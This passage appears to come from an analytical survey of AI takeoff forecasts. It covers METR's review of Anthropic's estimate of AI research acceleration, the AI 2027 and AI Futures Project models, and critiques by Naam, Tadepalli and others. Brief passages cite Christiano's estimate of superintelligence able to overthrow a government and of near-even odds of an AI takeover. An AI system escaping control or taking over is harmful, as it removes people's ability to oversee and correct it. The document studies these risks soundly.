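Anthropic was even less sure in the private version of the risk report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

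The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses thresholds of this kind to decide when AI research has become dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Even a small increase, such as from 1.97 to 2.03, may take a company past a threshold in its own rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, went further and judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules.

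METR and Anthropic may disagree less than these numbers suggest, because the numbers don't always measure the same thing. According to Benzinga's account, the August claim compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling is relative to the company's earlier pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, METR's estimates imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which is also below twofold.

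On the other hand, AI was already giving researchers some help between March 2024 and October 2025. If that help made progress 20% faster, the pace without any AI would be a little lower than in the calculation above, and today's speed-up would be about 1.9. Whether Anthropic had reached 2 in the summer therefore depends on small adjustments that nobody can make precisely. The speed-up is too hard to measure for a rule with a sharp threshold to suit it.

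thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August document for disclosing much that Anthropic could have kept to itself, on the assumption that the company hadn't silently left out the worst. The private version only partly bears out that assumption. Anthropic hadn't hidden a dramatic number, but it had given the public a firmer denial than its own analysis supported.

The company's estimates have since risen. Its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. These figures came out within weeks of each other, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all of them, so the rise may reflect better data as much as faster progress.

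Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding for the company, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In his full statement, printed by ETV Bharat, he said the analysis would cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

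### Tasks that are easy to score

The benchmarks in the index use tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade. The experiments on AI research showed that AI does much better at such tasks than at open-ended work. METR warns that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, according to a NewsBreak article by Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani (2026).

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it mainly improves skills a program can score. A doubling on the index could therefore come with a much smaller speed-up in the skills an AI researcher most needs, such as deciding what to work on.

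The technology writer Ramez Naam made a related objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He looked at how OpenAI's models scored on tasks taken from the company's real research, and interpreted the scores as flat. If AI were rapidly getting better at AI research, we would expect these scores to rise along with those on general benchmarks.

Naam's evidence comes from a different company and doesn't contradict METR's. AI can speed researchers up by taking over their easier tasks, even if it still can't do the hard ones that OpenAI chose for its tests. Pass-or-fail tests also give no credit for a mostly complete solution, which might still save a researcher hours. But if scores on real research tasks stay flat for long, the gains from the easier tasks should run out, and the acceleration would level off.

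METR also says the index could err in the other direction and understate how much more useful the models have become, because it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effect on the outside world. Some growth rates have also increased recently, and an average over the whole year since October 2025 would miss part of that increase. METR therefore thinks 2 could be too high or too low.

### Chips, and whether the pace can keep rising

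O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues against extrapolating from METR's doubling to an early superintelligence. A team with AI help can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but it still needs chip time, electricity and clean data to test the idea. Faster staff would therefore mostly lengthen the queue for hardware.

This is a good argument against expecting progress to speed up twelvefold just because staff work twelve times faster. It is a weaker argument against the doubling, since METR measured how fast finished models improved. Any time researchers spent waiting for chips slowed that improvement, so the 1.9-fold speedup already reflects those delays, though waiting for chips could still prevent another doubling.

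METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop further progress within twelve months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so O'Shei and METR can't really debate this in public.

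METR's result about training compute also covers only some of a company's chips. Others run experiments or the AI agents that help with the research, and Anthropic can afford many more of these chips each year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the company's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and points out that revenue pays for computing power. If Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments has been growing faster than it used to, that may explain some of the acceleration. METR's estimate leaves about 20% for causes other than AI, which may or may not be enough to account for the effect of the extra chips.

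AI assistance and additional chips overlap as explanations for faster progress, because a company that runs twice as many agents gets more help from AI by buying or reassigning chips. METR measured acceleration at a company whose computing power was growing, so its estimate is a poor guide to a software feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. In such a loop, a company that wanted more agents would have to take chips away from experiments or training.

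METR's estimate is more useful for checking whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would have required the 16-point index gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 to make research about ten times as productive. They had to rely on staff reports to judge whether it had. If algorithms are now improving three times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about two-thirds of that, research as a whole is two or three times as productive. That is well short of tenfold, and Anthropic's newest models are probably more than 16 points ahead of 3.7 Sonnet, which would raise the threshold further. Anthropic's staff would need to turn far more of their reported twelvefold gain into better models before the feedback could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people.

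## Forecasts and surveys of the time from automated engineer to superintelligence

METR estimated how fast one company was improving its models in October 2026. Forecasting a whole takeoff also requires guessing how much research separates an automated engineer from a superintelligence, and how much faster that research would go as the AI improved. Few people have estimated both, and the AI Futures Project has done so in the most detail. Its successive forecasts show how much the answer depends on judgement.

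### The arithmetic of the *AI 2027* forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assume the company uses no more computing power for training after that. They split the remaining path to superintelligence into three gaps, estimate how long people would need to cross each one without AI, and divide that time by a progress multiplier that covers only software. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

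| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Calendar time with AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
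| Superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The first gap would take four years of human research, which a constant multiplier of 5 would shorten to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or almost ten months. But the multiplier climbs towards 25 as the AI approaches the SAR milestone. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, it averages about 6 over the first of the four human years, 9 over the second, 14 over the third and 20 over the fourth. Those years then take about 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, a little under five months in all. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher brings the median down to about four months.

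The other two gaps work the same way. The 19-year gap takes three to four months as the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250, and the 95-year gap takes about two months as it climbs to 2,000. The three medians add up to about nine months, but the forecast's median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months, because each gap has a small chance of taking extremely long and the medians of such skewed estimates don't add up to the median of the total. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so the forecast allows for a takeoff that takes three months or one that continues past the end of the century.

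People alone would need 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 years for the whole distance. If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, the takeoff would last about 24 years. Halving all four multipliers would only double the forecast of about one year, to about two. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the multiplier continuing to climb, and much less on its exact value at any milestone.

### Where the estimates come from

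The four years between coder and researcher are an average over several cases. In one (25% chance), the coder lacks some skills that it could learn from new training exercises without more computing power, and people would need about two years to build the exercises. In another (30%), the training would also take much more computing power, so people would first have to make it more efficient, which might take five years. In the last (30%), progress requires a scientific discovery, such as a way for AI to learn from much less data. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would also take about five years, because the field overcame similar obstacles in the decade before they wrote.

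The 19 years come from a formula. Suppose AI matched the company's median researcher after researchers had put in ten years of work, and would match the best one after another five. Cumulative effort would then have grown 1.5-fold between the two. By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher is two more steps of that size away, so effort has to be multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which takes it from 15 years to almost 34 and adds 19 years of work.

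The result depends heavily on the guess of five years. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead, the formula would give 60 years for the next gap, and crossing it would take about eleven months of calendar time instead of three and a half. The guess of five years also implies returns to software research (r) of about 4, far above the central historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher figure by arguing that historical estimates mostly measure how efficiently a company can reproduce an old ability, and so undervalue algorithms that make new abilities possible. They may be right, but their figure rests on intuition rather than measurement.

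Kokotajlo chose some of the inputs and Lifland chose others, rather than each estimating all of them independently. They asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch about the first two gaps. Four gave a median of about half a year from coder to researcher, and three gave a year for the next gap, compared with 0.3 years for each gap in the main forecast. All of these people thought takeoff could be fast, but the FutureSearch forecasters expected these two gaps together to take about two and a half times as long.

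### Polls of AI researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the coder's multiplier of 5 by multiplying guesses about separate improvements. For example, they guessed that concentrating the company's chips on its most urgent project would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Extending this method to the SAR gave a multiplier of 417. This felt too high to them, so they relied on two estimates that used polls.

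The first estimate assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times faster. The chips don't speed up, so researchers have a thirtieth as much computing power for each day's worth of work. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their research to 60% of its usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because leading companies depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives an overall speedup of about 7 times. Without lowering the poll's figure, the speedup would have been about 14 times.

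They then tripled the 7 to account for having 30 times as many workers, which was another guess. For the effect of better workers, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real staff has a mixture of abilities, so they credited the SAR with a speedup of 2.5 times. Finally, they reduced the total to 26 because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

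The second estimate uses interviews that another team conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while computing power grew at its recent rate. The employees thought overall AI progress would go between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher, which gave 24.

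The two results that support a multiplier of 25 both include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Those friends also estimated that research taste alone accounted for a 3.25-fold difference between the best and median staff. Squaring that gives roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The final figure of 2,000 extends the same reasoning, so the eight friends' answers affect every multiplier after the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuition and call their polls informal.

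Another reason for caution about the interviews is that a forecast can change a lot depending on how the question is asked. When the five employees estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, their answers multiplied to about 14, almost three times the figure they gave when asked for the total. Nobody knows which answer is better.

Surveys of academics have larger samples but aren't much easier to interpret. A 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts drew responses from 738 machine-learning researchers. One question presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. On another question, the median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people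 at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply. That allows for a far slower takeoff than *AI 2027* does, though the researchers answered before ChatGPT came out.

AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey, AI academics' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given likelihood. People who had thought hard about the question would probably have given more consistent answers.

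### A model in three stages

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate forecasts for the superhuman coder and for takeoff with a single model that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to the length at which the team judges AI could replace a company's coders. The projected trend slows if growth in chips or staff slows, and speeds up as AI accelerates research.

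The second stage runs from the AC to the SAR. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how much research taste the AC already has, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better coding helps less and less because the supply of chips limits experiments. A fast takeoff therefore usually requires research taste to improve faster than good ideas get harder to find.

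In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised AI Futures Project's earlier timelines model. That model allowed each doubling of AI's task length to take less time than the last, which made the length infinite by a fixed date, almost regardless of what AI could do at the time. AI Futures Project still thinks the length should eventually become infinite, because some future AI will outperform people at tasks of any length. But its new model lets users choose an ordinary exponential trend, or an even slower one. titotal's objection affects the forecast date of the coder more than the length of the takeoff that follows.

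The new model moved the median date for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips, but the team itself says most of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding.

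Forecast takeoff also became slower. The old forecast gave roughly even odds that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the superhuman coder. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the AC and a 43% chance within three years. The starting milestones differ slightly, so the comparison is loose.

Lifland then adjusted these figures by hand to 30% and 60%. He thought the model left out some things that could speed up takeoff, such as AI helping to design and produce chips, or companies switching to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model very much on dates, and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds.

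### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They used the assessment to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which they judged to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

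This was a larger change than in August, when AI Futures Project last updated its forecasts and its timelines became only slightly shorter. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. An earlier estimate by the project, quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, had put the uplift from AI at only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that date.

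The model had not predicted METR's result. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. In December 2025, the team had moved its forecast dates later, mainly because it expected AI to help less before full automation. METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far. However, METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3 times, which would be much closer to the model's forecast. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failed forecast but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

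They therefore used several other methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
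| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't account for AI speeding up its own progress any further, so their dates could be too late. But they also rely heavily on recent evidence from one company, Anthropic. METR considered the staff reports very weak evidence, and Anthropic used its own models to grade how much of the research AI was leading. Five methods agree on 2027 or 2028, but their agreement is much less convincing because the same mistake about Anthropic could affect most of them.

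The last method gives the earliest date and is the hardest to trust. Lifland and colleagues took the existing model and discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations would have remained. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few that remain may match the 1.7 figure for the wrong reasons.

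In the typical simulation that passed, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, a prediction that experiments on AI research only partly support. Sherburn found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't tell what evidence an open-ended question required. The forecast dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

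The update also implies a fast takeoff. If the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 70% and the chance of TED-AI by then is 50%, a SAR that arrives by the end of 2027 would lead to TED-AI by then in about five of every seven cases. The forecast therefore requires both that a SAR arrives soon and that TED-AI follows quickly, and METR's measurements are mainly evidence about the first.

### Paul Christiano

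Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, wrote an influential essay arguing for a slow takeoff. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but gives his forecasts as a private individual.

In three public lectures in November 2026, Christiano predicted that AI capabilities would improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automated research on itself (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). On 16 November, he saw a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, within a year companies could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel's summary of their interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

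That forecast starts from today, so it covers both the time needed to build the automated researcher and the takeoff afterwards. For both to fit into twelve months, the takeoff would have to be short. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) reports that he expects AI to reach superintelligence within months once it starts to improve itself in this way.

Christiano relied on two new pieces of evidence, METR's assessment and the surge of AI results in mathematics in October, which he thought exceeded the previous decade's progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that something similar could happen in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that AI companies are investing far more in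 automating it.

The comparison with mathematics is useful evidence that AI can suddenly become productive in a field. It is weaker evidence of how long the next step would take, since ideas in machine learning take more resources to test. Christiano's one-in-three estimate allows for this uncertainty, since it leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive within the year.

Newspapers often report his estimate of superintelligence alongside his estimates of an AI takeover, but the two are separate. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That chance depends on both how soon the systems arrive and whether people can control them.

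### Which forecasts share the same evidence

After METR's report, several well-known people published short timelines within about three weeks. These were not independent confirmations, so the table separates forecasts that came before the report from those that came after it.

| Forecast | Published | Estimate | Relation to METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Before it |
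| Lifland, with the AI Futures Project model | December 2025 | 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the AC, 60% within three | Before it |
| Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project update | August 2026 | 50% chance of a SAR before 2029 | Before it |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | The report is their most important source |
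| Christiano | November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | He uses the report and the results in mathematics |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Slightly under 50% chance of a SAR in 2027 | He responds to the report and the forecasts based on it |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | 27 November 2026 | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | After it |

The first three forecasts don't depend on METR's measurement of Anthropic, but they come from the same small team. The next three all rely on one redacted report, so they would all be weaker if its estimate of a doubling were wrong. Christiano's forecast is partly independent because he uses mathematics.

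The people involved also know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the field is small and that Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. The forecasts may still be right, but three people who discuss the evidence together provide less information than three who reach a conclusion separately. Cotra has said some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones also reports that most people in this community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away, rather than a few months.

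thezvi thinks many of these changes were overdue. On his view, what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed about their internal progress should have shortened people's timelines months earlier, and METR's report mostly made them pay attention. If he is right, the report added less new information than the sudden change in forecasts suggests. He also worries that some people have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

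Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed less than Patel had expected. Both thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was likely enough that governments should plan for it. Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to test than a probability. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year, while Erdil expected AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

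### From AI research to everything else

Two critics accept that AI progress has been impressive but doubt that METR's report supports forecasts of an early superintelligence. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but later in November he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think the delay will come after AI research is automated, when AI has to get good at other work for which training data are hard to collect, so a faster pace at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds.

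This objection applies to the last gap in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected many of the skills of an AI that was extremely good at AI research to carry over to other fields. They guessed that becoming superhuman in all of those fields would take about half as much of an advance as going from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher. Since their whole final gap takes about two months, the AI has only weeks to master medicine, management, law and everything else. That could be right if general skill matters most. But if the AI needs experience it can get only in hospitals and offices, the forecast could be too short by years, even if every date up to the SAR is correct.

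Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to be confident. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam questions the earlier part of the forecast by comparing METR's benchmark results, and forecasts that extend them, with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI can reliably complete in practice are much shorter than those in the benchmark results and forecasts. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected.

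This is strong evidence against using the benchmark trend to measure what AI can do alone. It counts most against models that predict the Automated Coder by extending that trend. It counts less against the November update, because most of the update's methods use other measures and its main evidence comes from Anthropic, about which Naam had little data. But a SAR has to work without human help, so slow progress on real tasks would make a SAR in 2027 unlikely even if Anthropic's models kept improving twice as fast as before.

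### A twenty-year path

The essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes how superintelligence could arrive two decades after AI begins to build its own successors. It starts with large language models that can run the whole process of training the next model, using roughly today's methods. The rest of the path depends mostly on industry:

| Step | Dates |
|---|---|
| AI can build the next model without people | 2028–2032 |
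| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of physical work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can build as much computing capacity as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold | 2044–2050 |

The last step assumes that robot-run industry doubles in size every year, and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000.

In this scenario, AI thinks and applies its existing skills 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, but it learns difficult new skills only when developers train another model, which takes weeks or months. Removing people from the process wouldn't shorten this much, because most of the time is spent waiting for chips. Smaller models would train faster but probably wouldn't be capable enough to run the process, according to the essay.

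Eventually, 1,000 times more computing power would shorten each cycle a thousandfold. Research that would otherwise take 200 years could then take about ten weeks, and AI would soon discover how to learn quickly and improve itself without more chips. In this essay, "takeoff" means that final, software-driven burst. Progress before it is slow, whereas in *AI 2027* progress is fast for almost the whole period after the superhuman coder.

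The author presents the path as an upper bound on how long superintelligence would take if nobody made a fundamental discovery sooner and nothing disrupted development, although the title is easy to misread as a prediction. In the comments, the author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence before most surveyed academics do.

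The two accounts differ most on how much an automated researcher could help discover a new way of learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes a case in which the step from coder to SAR requires such a discovery. They guess that it would take people about five years, or at most a year with a multiplier of 5 or more. The slow path assumes that the discovery might take people decades, and that the first AI able to build its own successors wouldn't find it much faster than people would. That AI would run research but lack the taste of the best human researchers, so it would be closer to an Automated Coder than to a SAR. Some of the twenty years therefore come before the SAR.

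The author says it took, in some sense, more than 60 years to invent the transformer, as an example of how long fundamental discoveries can take. One reader replied that early computers couldn't have run a useful transformer, so most of those years were spent waiting for hardware. The reply weakens the case that ideas are inherently slow to find, but it supports the author's broader claim that much of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on having more chips. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also partly support that claim.

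The slow path also assumes that growth in computing power will slow after about 2028, as chipmakers run short of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and slow more sharply after 2032. *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast doesn't count on more chips for training either, but it expects better research taste to make up for the lack of them. Several readers thought the author was too pessimistic about hardware. They argued that chip designs will keep improving and that investors who foresee the demand will pay for factories and robots before AI makes the robots profitable.

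Kokotajlo shares some of the concern about learning. In December 2025 he wrote that he was unimpressed by most of the supposed limits of current AI but found two especially plausible: AI doesn't keep learning as it works, and it needs far more data than people do. A model that overcame both would remove the main cause of delay on the slow path, possibly long before robots had built a thousand times as many chips.
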